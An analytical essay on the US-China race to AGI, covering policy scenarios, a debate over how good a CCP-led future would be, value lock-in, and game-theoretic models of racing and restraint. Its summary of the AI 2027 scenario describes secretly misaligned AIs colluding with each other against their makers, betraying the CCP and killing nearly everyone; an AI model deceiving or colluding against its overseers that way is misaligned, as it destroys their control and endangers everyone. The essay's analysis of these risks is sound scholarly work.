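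Sabotage is another possibility. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to disable the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Both that headline and The Star's, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), emphasize the most violent option. Stokes's formal recommendation is milder than a strike. He wants the government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

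Still, this advice shows that Stokes, a serious American analyst, doesn't expect the United States to accept a Chinese lead quietly. Chinese officials presumably get similar advice about an American lead. A realistic Chinese-led scenario should therefore include American spies and hackers trying to end the lead, and the risk that either side escalates. "Authoritarian Advantage" includes no such resistance because the United States in that scenario is too busy with trouble at home.

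Other recommendations by Stokes, such as the programs to cushion AGI's social effects, would help with that trouble. He also wants the United States to counter the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries democratic alternatives without needlessly restricting their choices. These measures address the unrest and surveillance exports in RAND's Chinese scenario and the cheap AI exports in Anthropic's second scenario. The United States could adopt them now, before anyone knows who will get AGI first.

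RAND has also run exercises in which participants decided how the American government should respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on several that used a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

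This result is a problem for the argument that AGI is safer in American hands because of American institutions. If officials believe that everything depends on getting there first, they have a reason to skip consultation and review, which are part of what makes those institutions better. The exercises also show how harmful it can be to leave "AGI" undefined. Someone who uses it for a system that can do most office work may think there are years to respond, while someone who means superintelligence may think there are weeks, so the two can disagree completely about policy even if they agree about China.

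### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of an AI race between the two countries is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that automates AI research, and China steals one of OpenBrain's models but stays behind. The story then splits into two endings.

In the first ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI is secretly misaligned. The American and Chinese AIs strike a deal that serves their own aims, and the resulting system kills nearly everyone. In the second ending, the Americans slow down long enough to build AI they can control, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. The Chinese AI is misaligned in this ending too. It secretly bargains with the American AI and later helps bring down the CCP.

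*AI 2027* has no scenario in which China leads with an AI that obeys it. Its second ending is a useful picture of an American lead, but it can't be used to compare the two countries because only the Americans control their AI. The CCP loses power because its own AI betrays it, so the ending doesn't show what the CCP would do with an obedient one.

### The same lead in different hands

A fairer comparison would assume the same 18-month lead for either country, with AGI that obeys its government. It would also assume that nuclear weapons still deter, that neither side attacks the other's AI projects, and that both societies cope equally well with automation. The evidence so far suggests where the two outcomes would differ most.

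Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, would have the most to lose from a Chinese lead. An American lead would make an invasion harder, although Beijing might be tempted to act before the lead grew.

China could also use a lead in AGI to put pressure on governments that displeased it. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine. If China had the best AGI, it could threaten to withhold access, which would be much harder to replace than a market for barley or wine. The United States also uses tariffs against its allies, but Australians could expect a different American president within a few years, who might change the policy.

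Which country leads would probably matter less inside China than advocates of racing suppose, since the CCP would have capable AI either way. A lead might still help the CCP by making its surveillance more accurate and outside pressure less likely to weaken it. A Chinese lead would expose the United States to more dangerous cyberattacks and reduce its influence, but nuclear deterrence would still protect Americans from conquest.

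On these assumptions, a Chinese lead is clearly worse than an American one, and most of the harm falls on Taiwan, China's neighbors and people whose rulers buy Chinese surveillance technology. The difference would be much larger if AGI could disarm a nuclear power, because the leading country could then dictate terms to everyone. None of the published scenarios below describes China in that position.

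| Scenario | Who leads | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, "The New '90s" | United States, by more than a year | Government control of AGI, social peace at home, rivals too weak to resist | Rapid growth and military strength; Washington decides who gets AGI |
| Pavel and colleagues, "Authoritarian Advantage" | China, mainly in using AGI | AGI favors autocracy; American society is in disorder | Near-perfect repression, more Chinese influence, weaker American alliances |
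| Pavel and colleagues, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" | United States and its allies | AGI favors neither attack nor defense; allies cooperate on chips | A widening lead, with AGI in broad use |
| Pavel and colleagues, "Cold War 2" | Neither | AGI is expensive, and attempts to deny it to rivals fail | Rough parity, little cooperation on safety, risk of war |
| Pavel and colleagues, "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | United States, at first | China believes it is falling behind forever | A crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, that could become a war |
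| Anthropic, first scenario | United States, by 12 to 24 months | Tighter chip controls and less distillation | Democracies set the rules; China is deterred |
| Anthropic, second scenario | United States, by a few months | Loopholes stay open; China adopts AI faster | More Chinese hacking and cheap AI exports |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | United States, narrowly | Both countries' AIs are misaligned | AI takes over and kills nearly everyone |
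| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | United States | Only the American AI is under control | A small American committee holds great power; the CCP falls |

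## How good the long-run future would be under Chinese leadership

The published scenarios of a Chinese lead cover a few years or decades. If AGI gave one country lasting control of the world, its rulers could shape the lives of everyone born afterwards, including settlers on other planets and perhaps conscious computer programs. Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, considers that longer future in his October 2025 essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* Delaney, who isn't American, already favored an American lead but wondered whether that was only because he had more friends in the United States than in China.

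He still favored it afterwards, for an unusual reason. He expects most people to live fairly well under lasting Chinese rule, but he thinks the great loss would be the much better lives that they or their descendants could have had.

### Fairly good lives

Delaney argues that some common complaints about the CCP matter less over the very long run. He calls the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs deeply tragic, but he expects nearly everyone in a CCP-run future to be culturally Han Chinese, either because the Party forcibly assimilates minorities or because few of them help settle space. The victims of this century would be few compared with the trillions of people in that future.

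Delaney thinks repression might also ease, because he agrees with Alexander that secure rulers need it less. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted violence, so the police wouldn't need to look for rebellious thoughts beforehand. He grants that entrenched dictatorships have rarely become less repressive, and that being free to speak may not add much to people's lives if their speech can't change anything. He tentatively predicts that people would have somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have now.

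Central planning has failed partly because no planner could handle all the information that markets process through prices. Delaney thinks superintelligence could handle that information well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, even if it never quite matched a market.

Life in China today gives his prediction modest support. A commenter called Arepo looked up the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. China scored 5.92 and ranked 68th of 147 countries, behind Taiwan (6.67) and South Korea (6.04) but ahead of Indonesia (5.62), a democracy. China came first in a 2023 Ipsos poll, but the poll was online only and so missed much of the poorer half of the population.

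These scores describe people whose work the government still needs. Delaney thinks the CCP would probably provide for people even if it no longer needed their work, but he would be more surprised if the United States let its people fall into poverty than if China did.

### The loss of moral progress

Over the last few centuries, many people came to care about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, and Delaney thinks the best possible future would look quite strange to anyone now alive. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly believes that the best future is a very narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately, according to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*.

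Delaney expects a CCP-run world to fall short of the best long-run future. Power would stay with one or a few leaders, whose opinions would be hard to challenge. New moral ideas would also be scarcer, because he believes most of them have come from the West. Even if there is no moral truth to discover, he thinks open debate would lead to a future that more people liked.

He concludes that an American lead is better, though he told a commenter that he was quite uncertain how much better, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China. He also expects a Chinese lead to mean less work on preventing an AI takeover, which belongs under premise 4.

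### An example with invented numbers

Rate the average life on a scale where 10 is fairly good and 100 is as good as lives could become after a great deal of moral progress. Suppose that average welfare starts at 10 whichever country leads, and that the population is the same size in both cases. Later moral progress raises welfare to 100 with a chance of 30% under an American lead and 10% under a Chinese one. Expected welfare is then:

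- American lead: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37
- Chinese lead: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

The American future is almost twice as good, although nobody alive at the start is any better off in it.

Most of this difference comes from the assumption that lives could become ten times better. If the best possible life rated 12, the scores would be 10.6 and 10.2, and few people would take a serious risk to gain 0.4 points. So on this argument, someone who thinks a fairly good life is nearly as good as life gets has little reason to care who leads.

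### What the verdict leaves out

The essay's conclusion also depends on Delaney's choice to add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so that a larger population makes a future better. If a Chinese-led future had twice as many people, its total in the example would be equivalent to 38, narrowly more than the American one. A person who cares about average welfare would ignore the extra people. A person who cares mainly about those alive now and their children would ignore most of the later moral progress too, and compare how the two governments are likely to treat people over the next few decades. An American lead probably still comes out better on that comparison, but by much less than Delaney's word "astronomical" suggests.

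Delaney gives liberty and democracy no value apart from their effects on welfare, and admits that a CCP-led future looks considerably worse to anyone who values them for their own sake. If we subtract 3 points for a lack of political freedom in futures where moral progress doesn't bring it, the Chinese score falls from 19 to 16.3, a small change compared with the effect of moral progress. But many people would refuse to assign freedom a number. They would consider a contented population with no say in its government a failure, however high its welfare.

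His treatment of minorities has the ugly consequence that the more thoroughly a government assimilates a people, the fewer of them count in the future total. Anyone who thinks that destroying a people is a grave wrong, no matter how many others live later, will judge a Chinese lead more harshly than he does. The camps in Xinjiang matter even if only total welfare counts, because they are evidence of how the Party treats those it finds inconvenient, which might one day include trillions of digital minds.

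### Does moral progress come mainly from the West?

When a commenter asked for a source for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, Delaney called the claim "vibes-based". He often hears about advanced science from China but rarely about advanced philosophy, and he admits that what he hears is slanted toward the West. He also measures moral innovation partly by the popularity of utilitarianism, longtermism and effective altruism. He holds these views himself, so a Confucian using the same method would get a different ranking.

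The historical record is mixed. Another commenter, Joseph Chu, brought up Mohism, a Chinese school of philosophy that, more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians, judged actions by their benefit to everyone. In the sixth century, Emperor Wu of Liang pressed Chinese Buddhist monks to give up meat. Delaney himself notes that the Soviet Union brought women into paid work earlier than the West did, and in 1950 the CCP outlawed forced marriage and concubinage. Western countries led the campaign to abolish slavery, but they had also built the Atlantic slave trade.

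Still, Delaney is probably right about the last two or three centuries, when movements for women's votes, gay rights and animal welfare mostly began in Western countries. Those countries were also the richest for most of that time. He concedes that concern for animals may come with wealth, in which case China could catch up. Kevin Xia, another commenter, suggested that China's practical attitude to technology might even help it replace factory farming sooner than the United States, where meat substitutes are a partisan issue. Florida, for example, banned the sale of lab-grown meat in 2024.

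Delaney also mentions that China ranked last of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of national income compared with 1.44% in the United States. He rightly puts little weight on this. Chu explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere, and that scandals at the Red Cross had made donors wary.

We may learn more about moral progress from Mohism's rise and decline than from where it began. It flourished while several Chinese states competed and employed rival thinkers, and it faded after the Qin and Han dynasties united the country and the Han made Confucianism the official doctrine. Historians disagree about why it faded, but its history fits the view that new moral ideas need a society with more than one center of power. That view supports Delaney's conclusion better than the claim about the West does.

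### What Taiwan suggests

Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage but is a democracy, and Delaney thinks it does much better than the mainland on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation. He infers that the problem lies more in the CCP's system of government than in Chinese values.

Taiwan's history strengthens the comparison, because it was a dictatorship within living memory. It was under martial law from 1949 to 1987, held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. But one case can't settle the matter. Taiwan spent 50 years as a Japanese colony, has long relied on American protection, and is much richer per person than the mainland, and any of these may have helped it liberalize.

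The record of mass killing also suggests that political systems matter more than culture. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus co-wrote, attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The essay's classifications are debatable, and few people lived in democracies for much of that time, which partly explains the low share. But Nazi Germany arose within the Western culture that Delaney credits with moral progress.

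The risk of an American dictatorship also weakens this argument if the system of government is what matters. Delaney accepts that the risk is real but still prefers that risk to an existing autocracy. In the example, a 50% chance of a dictatorship no better than the CCP would cut the American score from 37 to 28, halving the American advantage.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends a different response to the same risk, which is to prevent any single country, even a democracy, from dominating the world. One way would be to build AGI through an international project. Another would be for democratic allies to take a larger part in making chips, which would give them some leverage over the US government.

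### Whether pluralism would survive AGI

Wei Dai made the most forceful criticism of the essay. He wrote that he was "pretty torn" and might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, despite his family's history with the Party. He considers both futures incredibly risky if AGI comes soon.

One of his reasons is that Western culture also includes terrible moral ideas. His example is the belief that some acts, or even thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. Far more people in the West believe this than believe in longtermism. A free society lets people spread bad ideas as well as good ones, and the good ones won't necessarily prevail.

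Wei Dai also doubts that pluralism would survive AGI in any country. Delaney had wondered whether the future economy might be too complicated for one central planner, in which case independent decision-makers would still be needed. Wei Dai replied that each decision-maker would probably be a copy of the central AGI, or share its values, because agents with the same goals waste less effort on conflict. Even an economy with billions of participants could then lack a diversity of values.

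Western pluralism might also survive in a frightening form. Wei Dai imagines groups breaking away to found space colonies with enormous computing power and their own rules, where nobody could stop them from abusing the minds they created. This is nearly the opposite of his other fear, but either outcome would spoil the future Delaney hopes for.

Elias Au-Yeung made the related point that an American-led future could turn out much better or much worse than a Chinese-led one. In the example, if the American lead had a 20% chance of a future rated −100, and the chance of a merely decent future fell by the same amount, the American score would drop from 37 to 15, below the Chinese 19. The two scores are equal when the chance of disaster is about 16%. Au-Yeung's point shows that more freedom to change is an advantage only if the changes are likely enough to be good. It doesn't show that a Chinese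 lead is safer, because nobody knows the real chance of disaster, and a single dictator could also cause one.

### A survey on eternal punishment

In February 2026 Althaus responded to Wei Dai's example with contrary survey results. About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently favored eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans, even though most Chinese people are atheist or agnostic.

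*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the full results. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks and met other conditions. One survey statement began, "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and specified extreme suffering forever for all evil people. Respondents counted as consistent if they agreed with such a statement, chose "Forever" from 11 possible lengths of punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. For the statement about hell, 11 to 14% met all three criteria in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

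Wei Dai suspected that many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly. Clare Harris, who analyzed the data, replied that careless people would seldom give the required combination of answers. A rough calculation supports her. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement 3 times in 7 and pick "Forever" 1 time in 11, so only about 4% of random clickers would give both answers. People who always chose the last option could still have raised the figures.

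The gap between China and the United States is less reliable than each country's figure. The researchers recruited American and British respondents through one website and everyone else through another. Of the Americans from the first website, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in a separate American sample from the second, which is much closer to the national figure. The survey may therefore have understated American support for hell. Also, if respondents were split evenly among the six countries, each country would have had about 180, too few to rule out chance as the cause of a five-point gap.

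The survey also asked ordinary people about a strange hypothetical, while a controllable Chinese AGI would obey Party leaders, whom nobody surveyed. Althaus and his co-authors themselves describe the CCP as pragmatic and free of religious fanaticism, though they add that it enforces ideological conformity. The survey is reasonable evidence against the view that cruel ideas about punishment are mainly Western, but weak evidence that a Chinese-led future would be crueler.

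### How rulers could make their values permanent

The commenter titotal objected that Delaney treats the CCP's values as fixed, when the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century, including after Mao's death. Delaney replied that rulers with superintelligence could prevent such changes.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that AGI could let a government keep control of the future indefinitely. Leaders have always lost control eventually, because they die, their successors want different things and their institutions drift. AGI could remove all these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and have every military and police robot obey that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that nobody could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check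 that later versions hadn't drifted.

A ruler might also live indefinitely, through better medicine or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

The government could design its citizens. Most new minds would probably be AIs, and their makers would choose what the AIs wanted. States might learn to choose what children want too. Such a dictatorship would need no secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it. Delaney's prediction that repression would ease could come true this way. People would say in surveys that they were happy, and nobody would be able to imagine anything better.

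Moral progress could also stop in free countries. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, it might stop if parents and companies designed new minds to share the opinions of the day. Competition could have a similar effect. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a stable universe in which the values that spread best become the most common, whether or not anyone would have chosen them.

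It is hard to say how much Chinese leaders would want to make their doctrine permanent. Althaus et al. guess that only 5 to 25% of Party members are true believers, and cite a finding that 40% of members believe in feng shui, which conflicts with Marxist materialism. But if a few people hold all the power, the beliefs of ordinary members matter little. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested asking instead whether those at the top would use AI to become wiser. Delaney thought wise advice from an AI might be enough, though only if the ruler were willing to listen.

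As one safeguard, Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them. It notes that Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. Congress already puts expiry dates on some surveillance powers, though it often renews them. China moved in the other direction in 2018, when it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, one of the few formal rules that could have forced Xi to give up an office.

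## When racing is the rational choice

Someone can be sure that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one without knowing how much danger is worth accepting to prevent it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how the harm of a Chinese lead and the danger of racing combine, though it can't measure either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, does this with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

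### Two countries and two speeds

In the model, each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, with less effort put into reducing risks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them builds AGI and gets a payoff of *A*, while the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace still builds it with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which covers the added danger of misuse, war or an AGI that nobody controls.

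Suppose China stays at the baseline. The United States can expect these payoffs:

- at the baseline: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- accelerating: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the gain from racing. Accelerating raises the chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. The right side is the added danger from the extra speed. Premises 2 and 3 of the race argument are claims that *A* − *B* is large, and premise 4 is a claim about *c*.

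If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither accelerated, since they would have the same even chance of winning without the danger. If the gain is smaller than *c*, mutual restraint is stable because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries could end up with either. This is a coordination game, and it is roughly what Katzke and Futerman mean when they call the race a trust dilemma.

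### A worked example

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 60, or 12 points. The first row below shows what a country can expect if *c* is 8. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 40, *c* = 8 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 |
| *B* = 40, *c* = 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |
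| *B* = 80, *c* = 8 | 90 | 86 | 78 | 82 |

In the first row, a country that accelerates alone gains 4 points, so both accelerate and each ends up with 62 instead of 70. In the second, racing is more dangerous, and a country that accelerates alone drops from 70 to 62, so mutual restraint can hold.

In the third row the danger is back to 8, but the country that comes second now gets 80. The gain from racing falls to 4 points and the dilemma disappears, though the technology is no safer. Only the payoff for coming second has changed, so a judgment about how bad a rival's lead would be can determine whether there is a dilemma. If an American official instead rated life under a Chinese lead at −100, the gain from racing would be 40 points, and the official would accept more than three times as much danger as in the first row.

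These points have no natural unit, but we can turn them into probabilities. Suppose human extinction means losing 600 points, ten times the difference between coming first and second in the first row. Accelerating is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Someone who thought extinction was no worse than losing the race would accept an increase of up to 20 percentage points.

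There is also a limit to how much danger a country should accept. Even if accelerating guaranteed first place, the country would gain only half of *A* − *B*, because it had an even chance of winning without accelerating.

### When the rival is already racing

Now suppose China accelerates. The United States expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* if it holds back and 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* if it accelerates too. Accelerating is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is always positive. The cost *c* drops out because the United States bears it either way. In all three rows of the table, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too.

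This is the race argument in formal dress, and it matches the reply that a commenter on LessWrong made to Tegmark.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same cancellation for countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost to each country of a catastrophe, *I* the cost of the investment and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are:

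- deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A catastrophe would do a country the same harm whether it or its rival deployed the AGI, so the risk doesn't affect which option is better. If the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the investment costs 10 and the loser of the race gets nothing, a country will want to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deploying has a negative expected value until AGI is worth 62.5. The Lowy Institute's article calls the range between those figures the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the second figure would rise to 512.5 but the first would stay at 12.5, so countries would have the same incentive to race despite a much larger expected loss.

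Tan also shows how a government's confidence in its own caution can speed up a race. Suppose each government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Each then believes that deploying first lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200 points, that reduction is worth 20 points, twice the cost of the investment, so each government would deploy even an AGI that had no other benefit. Americans who point to the poor safety record of Chinese developers therefore have a real reason to want to deploy first, but this reason grows stronger as the danger grows. Chinese officials may feel the same way about American companies.

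Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. With the same numbers, if the loser were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, neither country would deploy until AGI was worth 112.5, which is when a planner who cared about both countries would deploy it. This resembles raising *B* in RAND's model. It also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a share of the benefits, provided China believes the offer.

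Tan argues that RAND's coordination game describes countries that have not yet started to race, whereas a country already in a race must take its rival's acceleration as given. But a real government seldom knows for certain what its rival will do. RAND's payoffs also show how confident it would need to be. When the gain from racing, *G*, is smaller than *c*, restraint is better by *c* − *G* if China holds back and worse by *G* if China accelerates. Restraint is therefore the better bet if the chance that China holds back is greater than *G*/*c*. (Abraham and colleagues do not derive this rule, but it follows from their payoffs.)

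In the second row of the table, *G*/*c* is 12/20, so the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 60% likely to hold back too. An official who put that chance at 20% would hold back only if the danger subtracted more than 60 points, the difference between coming first and second. So if the danger is great enough, the argument for racing fails even if China will probably race.

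### When a second racer adds danger

The cost *c* cancels only because Abraham and colleagues set it to the same value whether one country accelerates or both do, which assumes that a second racer adds no danger. They mention dropping this assumption as a possible extension but don't work it out, so the derivation that follows is not theirs.

Let *c*′ be the cost when both accelerate. Against a China that accelerates, the United States now gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*′ by accelerating and *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* by holding back. Accelerating pays only when

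(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*′ − *c*

In the second row of the table, *c* is 20. If a second racer doubles the danger to 40 and China accelerates, the United States gets 30 points by racing too and 38 by holding back. Each country should hold back whatever the other does. Whenever a second racer exactly doubles the danger, *c*′ − *c* equals *c*, so the test for racing is the same whether the other country races or holds back, and the United States doesn't need to predict what China will do.

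If *c* is 8 and *c*′ is 24, the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other doesn't. A country gets 74 by accelerating alone, but if its rival accelerates, it gets 50 by holding back and 46 by joining in. Each government would have an incentive to announce that nothing could stop it from racing, in the hope that the other would hold back. If both followed through, they would get the worst result. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their conclusion assumes a fixed *c*.

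How much danger a second racer adds depends on how AGI would go wrong. Two hurried projects create two chances of losing control, and each pressures the other to skip tests. If the two risks are small and independent, *c*′ is close to twice *c*. But if the first AGI could prevent any later one from doing harm, only the winner's carelessness would matter, and *c*′ might be little more than *c*. The race argument is therefore stronger for people who expect the first AGI to gain a sudden, decisive advantage than for those who expect several AGIs to coexist.

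RAND's model also applies *c* when the careful country wins, as if its rival's haste had made the careful country's AGI dangerous. That makes sense for the danger of war, but for the danger of losing control, it would be more natural to apply *c* only when the hasty country wins. A country that holds back against a racer would then have a chance *x* of avoiding *c* altogether, so accelerating would be better only if the gain exceeded *xc*. With a gain of 12 and *x* at 0.3, the country should hold back if *c* is above 40.

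Roussel and colleagues build this possibility into their model of superintelligence. They assume that a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that one that pauses has none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give two thresholds for when pausing is the best choice. If the rival pauses, a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the rival races, it must be at least 8.9 times as bad. With twice as much uncertainty, the second threshold falls to about 2.2, because a country that cuts corners is less sure of getting ahead.

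A leader has more reason to be cautious than a follower. With a modest lead and little uncertainty, the leader should pause even if its rival races once a catastrophe is about 4.3 times as bad as winning is good, while the follower's threshold rises to 13.4 times. A longer lead can produce what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Many Americans fear that a pause would lead to this, but in the model it happens only if the follower is not too worried about catastrophe.

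These results depend heavily on assuming that pausing removes all the danger. If careful development still had a 10% chance of catastrophe, holding back would reduce the risk much less, and the case for letting a rival get ahead would be weaker.

### Slowing down or stopping

In RAND's model, two countries both build AGI even if they are careful, and one of them comes second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, instead considers a halt in which neither country builds superintelligence and nothing changes. The post responds to a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

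Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss from doom and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If China pauses, the United States gets 0 by pausing too and an expected (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* by building alone. So it should pause if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Ash's threshold of 50% is correct only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

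This formula does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, whereas in RAND's model that badness, *B*, can decide the game. The results differ because this formula is for a halt that both sides observe, so neither comes second, while RAND's model is for an agreement to slow down. A country that slows down may still come second, so it has to consider how bad that would be.

A Chinese lead still matters if China might cheat on a pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the chance of doom is 20%. The United States should then pause if it is more than 44% confident that China will too. If losing is worth −4 instead, it needs to be more than 67% confident. Someone who especially fears a Chinese lead can therefore support a pause, but has good reason to demand more assurance that China will observe it.

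By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* measures a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses to work on safety always loses security if its rival continues, and both countries reduce safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the model can't show whether a government that feared catastrophe would behave differently.

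### Choosing again and again

Governments can change course as AGI approaches, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and both countries earn some income from the AI they have. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, restraint is easier to sustain when *p* is high and careful development earns more before AGI arrives.

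Restraint becomes much easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. In one strategy, called a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate forever. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first row of the table, which was a prisoner's dilemma, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and interim income is the same at either pace. If one country cheats, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before its rival reacts, and the cheater gets 74 points. Otherwise both race and it gets 62. On average it gets 63.2, less than the 70 it would get by holding back.

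With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a two-thirds chance of building AGI before its rival responds. This weakens the common claim that a prisoner's dilemma makes agreement hopeless. But restraint would be hardest to maintain when AGI is close, because a single round might be enough to build it. The threat of a response also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

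### Enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, anywhere from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity therefore corresponds to *A* − *B* in RAND's model.

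If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities range evenly from 0 to *µ*, then each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero, while having five teams at full enmity raises it to 80%. Real rivals could hardly eliminate the danger just by disliking each other less, but the example matches RAND's third row in that people take fewer risks to win when losing is more tolerable.

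More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster. With two teams at full enmity, the chance is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67% if each team knows its own or both teams know both. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut corners to stay ahead. This is a reason to doubt Sarah Kreps's hope that rivals will be calmer if they can see each other's progress. But the teams in this model can't make agreements, so the result isn't an argument against checking whether a rival is keeping one.

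### Sabotage

Countries can also slow their rivals down. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation brings the most economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter both sides from trying for dominance, but in Root's basic model both countries sabotage each other.

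Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues found the opposite for repeated play with the grim trigger, so repetition alone doesn't guarantee restraint. In both studies, shared danger can help. Root finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the models leave out

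RAND treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead, and a leader may gain less from accelerating. If accelerating raised its chance of coming first from 90% to 95%, the gain in the worked example would be only 3 points, too little to justify a loss of 8. Accelerating might even reduce a country's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents could provoke a public backlash that stalled development. They also note that the second country might do better than the first by learning from it, in which case *A* − *B* would be negative and neither country would want to come first.

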